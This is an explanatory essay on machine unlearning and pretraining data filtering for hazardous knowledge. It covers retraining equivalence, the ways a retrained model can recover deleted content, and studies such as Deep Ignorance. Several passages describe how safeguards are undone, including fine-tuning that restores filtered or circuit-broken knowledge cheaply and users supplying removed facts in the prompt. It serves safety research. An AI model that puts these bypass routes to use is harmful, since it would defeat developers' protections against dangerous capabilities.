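# Is equivalence to retraining the right target for removing hazardous knowledge from AI models?

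## What does it mean for an unlearned model to match a retrained one?

Machine unlearning means removing the effect of chosen training data from a model after training has finished. A developer may want to do this because a person has asked the company to erase their records, because an attacker planted false examples in the data, or because some documents taught the model something dangerous. In each case, the developer wants a model that is nearly the same as the existing one but without the effects of the unwanted data.

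A model's training set is the collection of examples from which a training procedure computes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Unlearning divides the training set into a forget set, F, which holds the examples the developer wants to remove, and a retain set, which holds the rest. If the developer runs the same training procedure from the beginning on the retain set alone, the result is the retrained model, which the forget set cannot have influenced. Most research on unlearning takes this model as its target, so a method succeeds if nobody can distinguish the model it produces from a retrained one. This requirement is called retraining equivalence.

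Researchers define removing an example from a model by comparison with the model that would have existed had the example never been in the data. They use this indirect definition because a neural network doesn't store examples separately, as a database does, where deleting one row leaves the rest unchanged. During training, each example slightly changes many parameters, and each later change builds on the earlier ones. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that there is no clean way to find one training example in the parameters and cut it out.

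### Where the standard came from

Much of the motive came from European privacy law. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016), lets a person require an organisation to erase their personal data "without undue delay" on several grounds, including that they have withdrawn the consent on which the processing was based and no other legal ground for it remains. The article does not mention trained models, and lawyers still dispute whether it applies to them.

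The term "machine unlearning" is slightly older than the regulation. Cao and Yang coined it in 2015 in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, soon after the EU's highest court recognised a "right to be forgotten". Google had removed 171,183 links under that right by October 2014. Besides privacy, Cao and Yang worried about attackers who slip false samples into a malware detector's training data, and about simple nuisance to users. One member of their lab lent a laptop to a friend, who looked up the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The lab member kept receiving news about the show even after deleting the search.

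Cao and Yang already measured success against retraining. Their measure, completeness, is the percentage of test inputs on which the unlearned and retrained systems give the same prediction. It doesn't depend on whether the predictions are correct, so an unlearned system with 100% completeness makes the same mistakes on those inputs as the retrained one.

Their method met this standard for algorithms that depend on the data only through a small number of sums. A simple spam filter, for example, may need only counts of how many spam and non-spam messages contain each word. To make the filter forget a message, the operator subtracts it from the counts, which gives exactly the filter that retraining would have built. On Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, retraining to forget one polluted sample took over a day, while unlearning took less than a second. The retrained detector is also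 plainly what the operator wants here, because the damage came only from the polluted samples. It is much less clear whether hazardous knowledge also comes only from particular samples.

Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) began *Making AI Forget You* with an email from UK Biobank, a collection of genetic and medical records from half a million volunteers. The email informed one of the researchers that some participants had withdrawn and that nobody could use their data any longer. Researchers had already trained thousands of models on the collection. Ginart and colleagues proposed that each model should look as if its developer had trained it on only the remaining participants' data, and they developed this idea into a definition that is still in use.

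### The exact definition

Training the same network twice on the same data usually produces two different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random. The target for an unlearned model is therefore a distribution, meaning all the models that retraining could produce and the probability of each, rather than a single retrained model.

Write A for the training procedure, D for the full training set, R for the retain set and U for the unlearning procedure, which takes the model A(D) that the developer already has and the forget set F. Exact unlearning requires that

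U(A(D), F) and A(R) have the same distribution.

Unlearning matches retraining if it has the same probability of producing any given model as training on the retain set alone. Someone given one model could then study it for as long as they liked and still do no better than chance at guessing which procedure produced it.

Retraining satisfies this trivially, so the difficulty is satisfying it with less computation. Ginart and colleagues did so for k-means clustering, a method that sorts data points into groups around central points. One of their two algorithms rounds each centre to the nearest point on a grid and saves its intermediate steps. When a deletion request arrives, the algorithm checks whether leaving out that data point would have changed the rounded centres. Usually it would not, and the centres stay where they are. Otherwise, the algorithm retrains from scratch. Across six datasets,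 the two algorithms handled deletions more than 100 times faster, on average, than the ordinary approach. An exact deletion can thus leave the clusters unchanged, if the check shows that retraining would also leave them unchanged.

### The approximate definition

Nobody knows how to run such a check on a large neural network without doing most of the retraining, and most work accepts something close to equality. The best-known version comes from Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, who borrowed it from differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the distribution of a training procedure's output. Their (ε, δ)-unlearning requires two inequalities to hold for every set S of possible models:

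Pr[unlearned model ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model ∈ S] + δ

Pr[retrained model ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[unlearned model ∈ S] + δ

"Pr" stands for "the probability that", and "∈ S" means "belongs to S". S can be any set of models, such as all the models that complete a certain person's address correctly. The letter e is the constant equal to about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is a number, zero or larger, that limits the ratio between the two probabilities. δ (delta) is a small allowance for rare events that exceed this limit. The first line means that the probability that unlearning produces a model in S is at most e^ε times the probability that retraining produces one, plus δ. The second line is the same with unlearning and retraining swapped.

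If ε = 0.1 and δ is one in a million, e^ε is about 1.105. If 20% of retraining runs would yield a model that can output the address, unlearning may yield one between roughly 18% and 22% of the time. When ε and δ are both zero, the definition becomes the exact one. When ε = 3, e^ε is about 20, and the guarantee is weak.

The inequalities apply in both directions, so unlearning must be neither much more nor much less likely than retraining to produce any given kind of model. The definition therefore forbids removing too much as well as too little. Much of the disagreement over safety depends on the rule against removing too much, which is easy to miss.

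Neel and colleagues applied the guarantee to the published model, which has random noise added to its parameters, and let the developer keep a private version that need not satisfy it. Their proofs cover convex problems, where training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. Training a language model is not a convex problem, and nearly all methods with proofs are for simpler settings.

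Language model researchers therefore often compare behaviour instead of parameters. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, average the squared distance between the two models' predictions over a set of test inputs. They count the models as equivalent if the average falls below a chosen tolerance. This test is easier to use but proves less, since two models can agree on every test input and differ elsewhere. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, allow any reasonable measure of distance, over parameters or behaviour, as long as the comparison is with a model trained without the forget set.

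### Why researchers call retraining the "gold standard"

Retraining a model without the forget set is usually called the *gold standard* for unlearning. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) uses that phrase and *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) calls it the "golden reference point", though both add that retraining a large language model costs too much to be practical. There are two fairly good reasons to treat retraining as the standard. It removes the influence of the forget set with certainty, because data that never entered training cannot have affected the result. It also avoids arguments about what the model ought to know. Someone who wants a model to "forget chemistry that helps with weapons" has to decide where dangerous chemistry begins, but to match a retrained model they only have to list the examples to remove.

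Retraining costs too much to do routinely, so it serves as a standard for comparison. A company with many users may receive thousands of deletion requests, and it would have to retrain repeatedly even if it handled them in batches. Each run is also getting more expensive for developers at the frontier. In November 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimated that the computing power used to train frontier language models had grown by a factor of five each year since 2020, with training costs rising by a factor of 3.5 each year. At that rate, a new frontier model costs about twelve times as much to train as one from two years earlier.

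Nobody can afford to retrain a large model just to check an unlearning method against it, so researchers mostly test methods on a smaller problem. TOFU, a benchmark from 2024, consists of questions and answers about invented authors. Researchers fine-tune (briefly train further) one copy of an existing language model on all the authors and a second copy on all except those in the forget set, which takes little compute. They apply the unlearning method to the first copy, and the second stands in for the retrained model. TOFU's main score compares the probabilities each model assigns to true and false answers, using a statistical test to check whether the two sets of results could come from the same distribution. Yoon and colleagues complain that several later papers used TOFU's questions but dropped the second copy, so a method scored well merely by failing to give the right answer.

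Low-compute unlearning methods may be unable to match a retrained model at all. Yu and colleagues studied methods that use only the forget set, such as gradient ascent, which runs training backwards on the unwanted examples. They proved, for a simple linear model, that if two copies learn the same datasets in opposite orders and then go through the same unlearning steps, their predictions diverge exponentially. Both copies should end up close to the same retrained model, so at least one must fail to match it. In language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned on four datasets in four different orders, the loss of accuracy on school mathematics after unlearning varied by more than 20% depending on the order.

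One could object that each training order has its own retrained model, so there were always several targets. This makes little difference to the theorem, because those targets stay a fixed distance apart while the unlearned models keep moving further apart. The objection is stronger against the experiments, which ran for few steps. The result does not cover methods that also use the retain set, and it addresses whether a method can reach retraining equivalence, not whether that is a desirable goal.

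### What a correct unlearned model still knows

People tend to hear "the model has unlearned these documents" as "the model no longer knows what was in them". The definition promises something narrower. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, put it this way: unlearning in the classic sense removes only the "additional" knowledge about the forget set that existed because the model trained on it. If the retrained model can answer a question about the forget set, having picked up enough from the retain set, then the unlearned model should answer it as well. (They call this narrower operation untraining, and keep "unlearning" for the removal of a whole topic.)

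In a hypothetical example, a developer tests a language model on four-option multiple-choice questions about a hazardous topic. The original model, trained on everything, gets 70% right. A model retrained without the hazardous documents gets 45%. Random guessing would get about 25%.

The original model scores 70%, the model retrained without the forget set scores 45%, and guessing scores 25%. Training on the forget set therefore accounts for 25 of the original model's 45 percentage points above guessing, and the retain set alone is enough for the other 20. Retraining equivalence requires a score of 45%. By this standard, a method that lowers the score to 60% fails because it removes too little, and one that lowers it to 25% fails because it removes too much. Matching the score is not enough, because a developer could reach 45% by training the original model to give wrong answers to some questions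 it can answer correctly. That model would differ from the retrained one in which questions it got right, how it explained its answers and how it behaved under further training.

A safety team may look at the same figures and want 25%. Its concern is whether the model could help someone cause serious harm, regardless of which documents the help came from. Safety benchmarks tend to reflect this concern. WMDP, a widely used set of questions on biological, chemical and cyber hazards, counts lower accuracy as success and has no retrained model to compare with. Yoon and colleagues conclude that it measures the suppression of a capability, and would not use the word "unlearning" for it at all. Changing the term does not settle whether 45% is acceptable to the safety team.

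Deletion requests raise the opposite worry, that a company may spend a great deal on retraining, or on an elaborate approximation of it, and change almost nothing. One person's record may be a single example among many millions, and the model may give the same answers about it whether or not the record was in the training set. Triantafillou and colleagues observe that when examples have very low memorisation scores, the original model is already close to what retraining would produce.

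Retraining equivalence may be too weak a standard for safety, because it allows a model to keep any hazardous knowledge that the remaining data can supply. It may also be stricter than privacy requires for a deletion request, if the example left no detectable trace.

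## How can a model retrained without hazardous documents still produce what they contained?

In the multiple-choice example, the retrained model scored 45%, and the 20 points above guessing came from the retain set. Whether this should worry a safety team depends on how the model got the answers from the retain set and what else it could get from it in the same way.

Suppose the forget set contains a laboratory report that gives the exact temperature at which a new glue stops holding. A model retrained without the report could still produce that temperature in four ways. A trade magazine in the retain set may have printed the same figure. The retain set may describe dozens of similar glues that fail at similar temperatures, so the model can guess a close figure. It may list the glue's ingredients and explain enough chemistry for the model to work out the temperature. Or a user may paste part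 of the report into the prompt and ask the model to work out the rest.

A model can learn the exact figure from the magazine but can infer only a range from the similar glues, so the routes do not all provide the same kinds of knowledge. They also call for different remedies.

### Other documents contain the same information

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch. They then looked for 50-token training passages (a token is a word or part of a word) that a model could finish word for word when given the first half. They deleted those passages from the training data and retrained a model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted passages word for word.

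Most of these passages survived in the data as near-duplicates or shorter stretches of the same text, because the filter deleted only exact copies. When Liu and colleagues also deleted partial matches, the share fell to about 1%. A model could complete a few passages without any copy because they followed a pattern, such as counting. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the experiment in *Train Once, Answer All* with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which completed 74.4% of the passages although it had never seen any of them verbatim.

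These were ordinary passages, so neither 40% nor 74% is an estimate for hazardous knowledge. The fall from 40% to 1% is more useful because it suggests that when a model reproduces arbitrary text that was filtered out of its training data, it is usually because the filter missed a copy, and that a wider filter prevents most such cases. Surviving copies can contain any kind of hazardous knowledge, including exact quantities, as long as somebody else wrote it down. Removing a paper from the training data also removes any detail that appeared only in that paper.

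Bogen and colleagues make a similar point with CommonCanvas, a family of image generators that Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues (*CommonCanvas*, 2024) trained on roughly 70 million images with Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse. Because the training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, Bogen and colleagues treat CommonCanvas as a stand-in for a model retrained without the pictures a copyright owner would want removed. Given the prompt "Mickey Mouse", it still drew a recognisable Mickey Mouse. The data included people's own photographs of Mickey, some from Disney World.

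Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, got recognisable pictures of Spider-Man, Darth Vader, Iron Man and SpongeBob SquarePants from a larger CommonCanvas model. They conclude that a retrained model is not a reliable standard, because it can produce unwanted output even when, by that standard, there is nothing left to unlearn. The conclusion may be right, but the pictures are modest support for it. The paper shows only two per character, uses a different random seed and settings for nearly every one, and doesn't report how often the model succeeds. Beside them, it prints a training image of each character, so the model had seen Spider-Man, though not in a picture that Marvel owned.

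CommonCanvas is also an imperfect stand-in because it relied on two other models trained on data scraped from the web. One was its text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers, which came from an earlier project. The other wrote the captions for its training images. A strict retraining would have replaced both. Even with these models, CommonCanvas often failed to reproduce familiar characters. When Gokaslan and colleagues prompted a small version for Elsa from *Frozen* or for *The Lion King*, it drew neither recognisably, while Stable Diffusion 2, a similar generator trained on web-scraped images, drew a clear Elsa. Indirect prompts such as "ice princess" could still produce a character's likeness, though less often than with Stable Diffusion 2.

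As further evidence, Alkhatib and colleagues cite a language model whose developers tried to make it forget the Harry Potter novels. It still produces the word "Quaffle" when someone describes a sport played on broomsticks. But the developers fine-tuned an existing model and never retrained it without the novels. The example shows that this approximate method did not remove everything, but it doesn't show what a retrained model would know.

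### Similar material is enough for a good guess

A retrained model can also handle deleted examples because they resemble the ones it kept. Alkhatib and colleagues report that on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the original model labelled 84% of the deleted images correctly and the retrained model 33%. Guessing among the thousand categories would get about 0.1%, and the retrained model's accuracy above that came from the photographs it kept.

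Each model also produced a list of plausible labels instead of just one. The retrained model's list contained the right label for a forgotten image more than nine times out of ten, almost as often as the original model's. This is less striking than it sounds, because the lists get longer when a model's predictions are less certain, and a long enough list always contains the right label.

Text generators raise the same problem. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model which has seen many phone numbers may produce one particular number even after a developer has deleted every document containing it. The model can generate any phone number because it has learned what they look like, but nothing in the retain set links that number to its owner. Someone who asks for that person's number will almost certainly get a wrong one.

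A model can generalise in this way to whatever is typical of a class, such as how a type of equipment usually works, the normal order of steps in a standard procedure, or the common ways in which software fails. Cyber capabilities are probably the easiest to recover this way, since a model that can write and debug ordinary code has already learned much of what it takes to find a flaw in it. The model can't infer exceptions this way. If the new glue fails at an unusual temperature, a model generalising from other glues will confidently give the wrong answer.

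### The model works the fact out from harmless premises

A wider filter is much less use when no document in the retain set contains the hazardous fact and the model can deduce it. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, explain the difficulty with an example about animals. They divide knowledge into axioms, which are the smallest units, and theorems, which a model can build out of axioms. Their six axioms are ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. From these they define three animals:

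Cat = ear + eye + tail

Tiger = cat + big + striped

Zebra = big + striped + gallops

Suppose a developer decides that the model must not reason about tigers, deletes every document about them, and retrains. The new model still learns about cats, size and stripes from documents about cats and zebras, so it has all the concepts needed to describe a tiger as a large, striped cat.

The developer could also delete some of the parts. Without "striped", the model can no longer put together a tiger, but it cannot describe a zebra either. Deleting "tail" would damage its description of a cat. Every feature of the tiger also belongs to a permitted animal, so in this example any deletion that removes the tiger also damages something the developer wanted to keep. Bogen and colleagues give a more realistic example, in which the contents of a high school chemistry course are enough to derive the formulas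 of some toxic molecules. Making the substance takes much more than knowing its formula, but a developer who wanted to block even that step would have to remove school chemistry from the model.

Exact unlearning doesn't help, because its target is the retrained model, which keeps the premises and can still deduce the fact. Making an approximate method more accurate only brings its result closer to that model. Retraining equivalence also rules out a fix, because by that standard a method that left the model unable to put together a tiger would have removed too much, just as the method that pushed the test score down to 25% did.

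Shumailov and colleagues also argue that no unlearning method can remove forbidden knowledge better than never training on it. This follows only if the developer may remove nothing beyond the forget set. A developer who gave up on matching the retrained model could also remove enough related facts to block the deduction, which is the aim of deep unlearning. This may harm permitted uses less than the animal example suggests, since a real hazardous fact might depend on some premises that hardly anyone else needs.

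The example also makes deduction look very easy, because a tiger follows from just three items and the reader already knows to look for one. A model would have to pick the right premises out of an enormous retain set and combine them correctly, perhaps over many steps. *UnUnlearning* presents an argument without experiments, so it leaves open how often a model would succeed.

### How well do models connect scattered facts?

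*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether a language model could use hints spread across thousands of documents to infer a fact that no training document states, and then use that fact without writing out any reasoning. The researchers call this inductive out-of-context reasoning. "Out-of-context" means that the hints appear only during training, never in the prompt.

For one task, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on distances and directions. Each training example related a place with a meaningless name, such as "City 50337", to a real city at least 2,000 kilometres away. The five hidden places were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, with about 5,000 examples for each. No example identified any of them. Ten models fine-tuned this way gave the right city 56% of the time on average when asked for a place's real name. They gave the right dish an average probability of 57% when asked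 what people commonly eat there, with dishes from neighbouring countries as the wrong options.

The other four tasks were more abstract:

- In one, the models saw single coin flips and had to infer how biased each coin was. Their answers were not very accurate, but the researchers could tell from the probabilities whether a model had trained on a coin that lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. They were right for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models.
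- In another, the models saw inputs and outputs of 19 simple arithmetic functions under random names. They could afterwards write down the definitions of most of the simple ones, and did worse on functions that both multiplied and added.
- A harder variant mixed two functions without naming either. Here GPT-3.5 did poorly, though better than chance.
- The last task hid the values of variables, each 0 or 1, behind sums that revealed only whether the total was odd or even. GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80%.

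The researchers also put up to 200 of the same examples in GPT-3.5's prompt, without fine-tuning it or letting it reason step by step. It did worse than the fine-tuned models on every task and essentially failed on three. This suggests that the fine-tuned models had probably worked out the hidden facts during training, rather than just recalling examples when asked. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave to both.

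The researchers meant the hidden city to stand for a dangerous fact that a developer has removed, and the distances for hints that the developer has missed. The comparison is loose, because the fine-tuning data covered one narrow subject and held thousands of relevant examples, whereas real hints would be scattered among millions of irrelevant documents. GPT-3.5 had also already learned a great deal about Paris, so the task was to recognise a familiar city under a new name, which is easier than inferring a fact absent from its training data. The researchers thought it unlikely that models of the time could make such inferences where safety was at stake.

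That judgement was about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken, and later experiments have found that models can infer more kinds of things their training data never states. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to behave consistently in some way, such as always taking the risky option, and that some of the models could then report that they were risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a model that was trained to give bird names from the 19th century and began to behave in general as if it lived then. But these models inferred a character or a style that every training example expressed, whereas a missing technical fact does not show up in every document.

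Experiments on chains of facts are closer to the tiger example. A typical test gives a model two separate facts, that A's father is B and that B's teacher is C, and asks who taught A's father. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports that models can learn to answer without writing out the steps, but only with a lot of training data. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) reviews several studies which found that models needed training examples that already combined facts in this way, as well as the separate facts. The harmless premises of a hazardous fact would mostly be separate facts, so deducing it from them without writing out the steps seems possible but far from automatic.

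This is only somewhat reassuring, because reasoning models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, which *Connecting the Dots* deliberately excluded. A model that cannot combine two facts without writing out its reasoning may still recall one, write it down, and use it to find the other, though a monitor could at least read those steps.

Reasoning can't produce a number that the premises don't determine. Many hazardous details are of this kind, found by measurement or by trial and error. In *Connecting the Dots*, GPT-3.5 did recover one arbitrary number, the 883 in the function "x + 883", but each training example for that function contained the number as the difference between input and output. A measured value can require a lot of evidence; for example, telling a 70% coin from an 80% coin with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, however good the reasoning. Other documents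 contain no such evidence of the temperature in the glue report, unless other people have used it.

General principles are easier for a model to rebuild because textbooks explain them and thousands of documents apply them. The model is therefore more likely to deduce an explanation, a plan or which approach would work than the exact settings that approach needs. But a strong model may still narrow an unknown setting to a range small enough for a skilled person to test.

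### The user supplies the missing piece

Exact settings can also arrive in the prompt. Language models can carry out new tasks from a description or a few examples in the prompt, an ability known as in-context learning. Shumailov and colleagues coined the word "ununlearning" for its use to bring back knowledge that a developer has removed, or that the model never had. They write M for the original model, M̂ for the unlearned one and X̂ for the forbidden material, and describe the problem as

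M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂)

With suitable text in its prompt, an unlearned model can respond to the forbidden material much as the original did. If a model has unlearned tigers, a user can write that a tiger is a big striped cat, and the model can then discuss them. In a more serious example, a developer removes every mention of bombs, so the model no longer has the word. If a user describes such a device by its properties, under another name, the model may still be able to respond using the chemistry it retains.

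A user who can supply a missing fact doesn't need the model to repeat it. Someone who pastes in the glue's temperature, for example, learns nothing by getting it back. But a user may still need the model's help with long and difficult tasks. Bogen and colleagues describe a user who has found instructions elsewhere but cannot follow them, and a model that explains the parts the user doesn't understand. They also describe a user who lacks only one detail, harmless in itself. In both cases the model contributes general competence that it did not get from hazardous documents, so deleting them would not remove it.

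A model with a search tool could fetch the missing detail itself, so the user may not even have to find it. Shumailov and colleagues count documents that a model can retrieve as part of the knowledge available to it. Information supplied in the prompt or retrieved by search complements deduction, because measured values are hard for a model to derive but easy to paste or look up, while the general principles needed to use them are already in the retain set.

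Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also have to filter what goes into a model and what comes out. They don't expect filters to catch everything either, since whether a request is harmful can depend on its context. Training the model to refuse can show a malicious user which information is worth having. Bogen and colleagues note that a developer who publishes a model's parameters cannot make the people who download it run a filter.

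Surviving copies, generalisation and deduction explain why the retrained model scores 45% rather than 25%, and a safety team can reasonably object to a standard that preserves those 20 points. But even a model that scored 25% could use a document that a user pasted into the prompt. The usual multiple-choice tests would not reveal this, because they don't supply the missing material with the questions. Ununlearning therefore gives a developer little reason to prefer one unlearning target to another, but good reason not to rely on unlearning alone.

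## What happens when language models are trained without hazardous documents?

The 45% in the multiple-choice example is hypothetical. Getting a real figure requires training a model without the hazardous documents and testing it. Researchers have done this with models far smaller than frontier models, by filtering out the documents before training. A model trained this way is almost the same as a retrained model, with whatever the filter removes as the forget set. The main difference is that researchers usually repeat some of the remaining text, or add other text, so that the filtered model trains on as many tokens as the unfiltered one.

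### What *Deep Ignorance* removed

The most thorough test on a language model is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025). The team, mostly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion included a larger share of academic papers and worked instructions. The team wanted to keep the models from learning "biothreat proxy knowledge", which means facts about biology that are related to biological threats but not dangerous in themselves.

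The filter has two stages. The first flags any document that contains at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from the scientific papers underlying the biology part of WMDP, the hazard benchmark. This stage flagged 8.42% of the web documents. In the second stage, a small classifier checks the flagged documents and puts those it rates as harmless back into the training data. Together, the two stages used less than 1% of the computing power that training took.

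O'Brien and colleagues varied how they combined the stages. Their strong filter skips the classifier and deletes everything that the word list flags. Their weak filter also deletes every flagged web page, but it uses the classifier on the last 50 billion tokens, where it removed 4.96% of documents, compared with 9.36% for the strong filter.

The word list caught about 98% of the relevant documents in a test set. However, when the test set included ordinary web pages, only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. Its terms included "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells". The strong filter therefore deleted a lot of ordinary biology along with its target, and a model could have used some of that biology to deduce the missing facts.

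### What the filtered models still knew

A model can score 46% on WMDP's multiple-choice questions without knowing any biology, by always choosing the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two stricter tests. The first leaves out 405 questions that three other language models could all answer from the options alone, which leaves 868 "robust" questions. The second is a cloze test of 1,076 questions, in which the model is never shown the options together. The researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer after the question and count the most probable one as its choice.

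| Training data | Robust multiple choice | Cloze test | General ability (average of four tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | – |

Filtering lowered the models' scores on the cloze test to roughly the level of guessing and barely reduced their general ability. Using the classifier throughout, which deleted fewer harmless documents, gave similar scores of 35.25% and 25.74%.

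The multiple-choice result is less clear-cut. The unfiltered model scored 18 points above guessing and the strongly filtered one scored 10 points above, so more than half of the advantage remained. Luck would rarely change a score on 868 questions by more than about 3 points, so it is unlikely to explain the remaining 10.

Some of it is probably skill at taking tests. A model that sees all four options can compare them and rule out the odd ones, which the cloze test prevents. One of the team's failed experiments also suggests this. They rewrote the hazardous papers so that the facts in them were wrong, and trained filtered models on the result. The models' scores often went up, even though they couldn't have learned the right answers from wrong facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that text that sounded like biology helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

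The filtered models could also have learned some relevant knowledge from ordinary biology, enough to reject a wrong option but not to produce the right one. This would be generalisation from similar material, one of the four routes by which a retrained model can recover deleted content. The scores don't separate this knowledge from test-taking skill. Unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models, because extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents raised the scores of both by about 2 points.

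A low score might also mean that the knowledge is suppressed but still somewhere in the parameters. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training the models further. For comparison, they used circuit breaking, which scrambles how a finished model processes hazardous text. When they fine-tuned a circuit-broken model on unrelated Wikipedia articles, much of its hazardous knowledge came back. The articles could hardly have taught it that knowledge, so it must have been there already. The same fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' scores. When the team fine-tuned the filtered models on the hazardous papers themselves, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, those models resisted relearning more than ten times longer than models with safeguards added after training. Slow relearning is mainly useful here as evidence that the filtered models had never learned the material, though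 some researchers treat it as a goal in its own right.

Filtering did not protect against hazardous information in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of hazardous papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. When given the abstract, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking made it harder for a model to use the abstract, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination of them stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

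O'Brien and colleagues designed the test questions to be trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract. The test shows that filtered models can answer simple questions about a text on a subject that was removed from their training data. It doesn't measure how much they could help someone act on the information in that text.

### Removing words instead of documents

Deleting whole documents is crude because hazardous sentences also appear in documents about other topics. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from occasional lines quoted in the English web pages it was trained on. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) use this example to argue that filters should work on single tokens.

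Rathi and Radford's models, of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. A classifier marked each token in the training data as medical or not based on its context, since "virus", for example, can also be a computing term. They then used either *loss masking*, where the model still reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them, or *removal*, where a blank placeholder replaces them.

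Across a range of settings, filtering tokens reduced the models' knowledge of biology less than filtering documents did, for the same loss of medical knowledge. At the largest model size, the model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computing power, compared with about 30 times less for document filtering. The 7,000 figure is probably best read as "thousands", because the unfiltered models span only about two orders of magnitude in computing power and the figure seems to rest on extending a trend line below the smallest of them.

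Exam results agree with the measurements on text. On two sets of questions from Indian and American medical exams, the filtered models scored around chance, with no noticeable loss in science outside biology or in other subjects. The filtered models also answered common health questions in their own words, and one called bone cysts "a type of bacteria". A stronger model judged the token-filtered models' answers correct at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's.

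These results are better evidence about deduction than those of *Deep Ignorance*, because Rathi and Radford deliberately kept biology in the data. The models had many of the premises of medicine and still couldn't match medical students. But much of the knowledge that medical exams test, such as which drug works for which disease, comes from trials on patients, so medicine may be poorly suited to deduction.

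Rathi and Radford tested the common worry that filtering prevents a model from learning to refuse dangerous requests, because the model knows nothing about the danger. They trained their models to refuse health questions. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model did worse, refusing ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones. To refuse, a model seems to need only to recognise a subject as unfamiliar.

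### Larger models

Rathi and Radford found that both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew. They measured effectiveness by comparing a filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size. The unfiltered model improves quickly as it grows, so the gap widens even if the filtered model is improving too. A safety team cares about what the filtered model can do, and a wider gap doesn't show that a large filtered model is safe.

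Both quantities appear in an experiment on protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins as text models learn from words. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins in their training data. They then tested how closely each model's ranking of the effects of mutations matched laboratory results, using a correlation where 1 is a perfect match.

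On viral proteins, the unfiltered model's correlation rose by 0.196 from the smallest size to the largest, while the filtered model's rose by 0.071. The gap grew with size, as in the work on medicine, but the filtered model still gained 36% as much as the unfiltered one (uncertainty range 13% to 60%), even though its training data contained no viral proteins. The data did include some close non-viral relatives of them. The larger filtered models inferred more about viruses from the rest of biology than the smaller ones did.

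If hazardous knowledge in text behaves at all like this, the 20 points that the hypothetical retrained model gained from its retain set would grow with each generation of models. Proteins are a loose analogy for documents, but Rathi and Radford's filtered models also got better at predicting medical text as they got larger, though more slowly than the unfiltered ones.

Maiwald and colleagues judged filtering to be less durable. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for about $80 of computing time, even in the largest model. They estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting that text to be the main obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce.

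### When the filter misses something

Every filter misses some hazardous documents, and a model retrained on the filtered data learns from them. Rathi and Radford simulated this by flipping some of their classifier's labels at random. When the labels were accurate to begin with, even a few added errors made filtering noticeably less effective. A developer can compensate by making the filter delete anything remotely suspicious, but this also deletes more harmless text. Losing that text hurt larger models less, because they needed fewer examples to learn the harmless subjects.

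Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, take a different approach and keep the hazardous documents in the training data. They reserve a small part of the network for hazardous knowledge and delete that part when training ends. They sort documents by how confident the labels are:

- Documents labelled hazardous may change only the reserved parameters.
- Documents that are confidently labelled safe pass through the network with the reserved parameters set to zero, so the model learns to manage without them.
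- Uncertain documents, which include any hazardous ones that the labels missed, may change every parameter.

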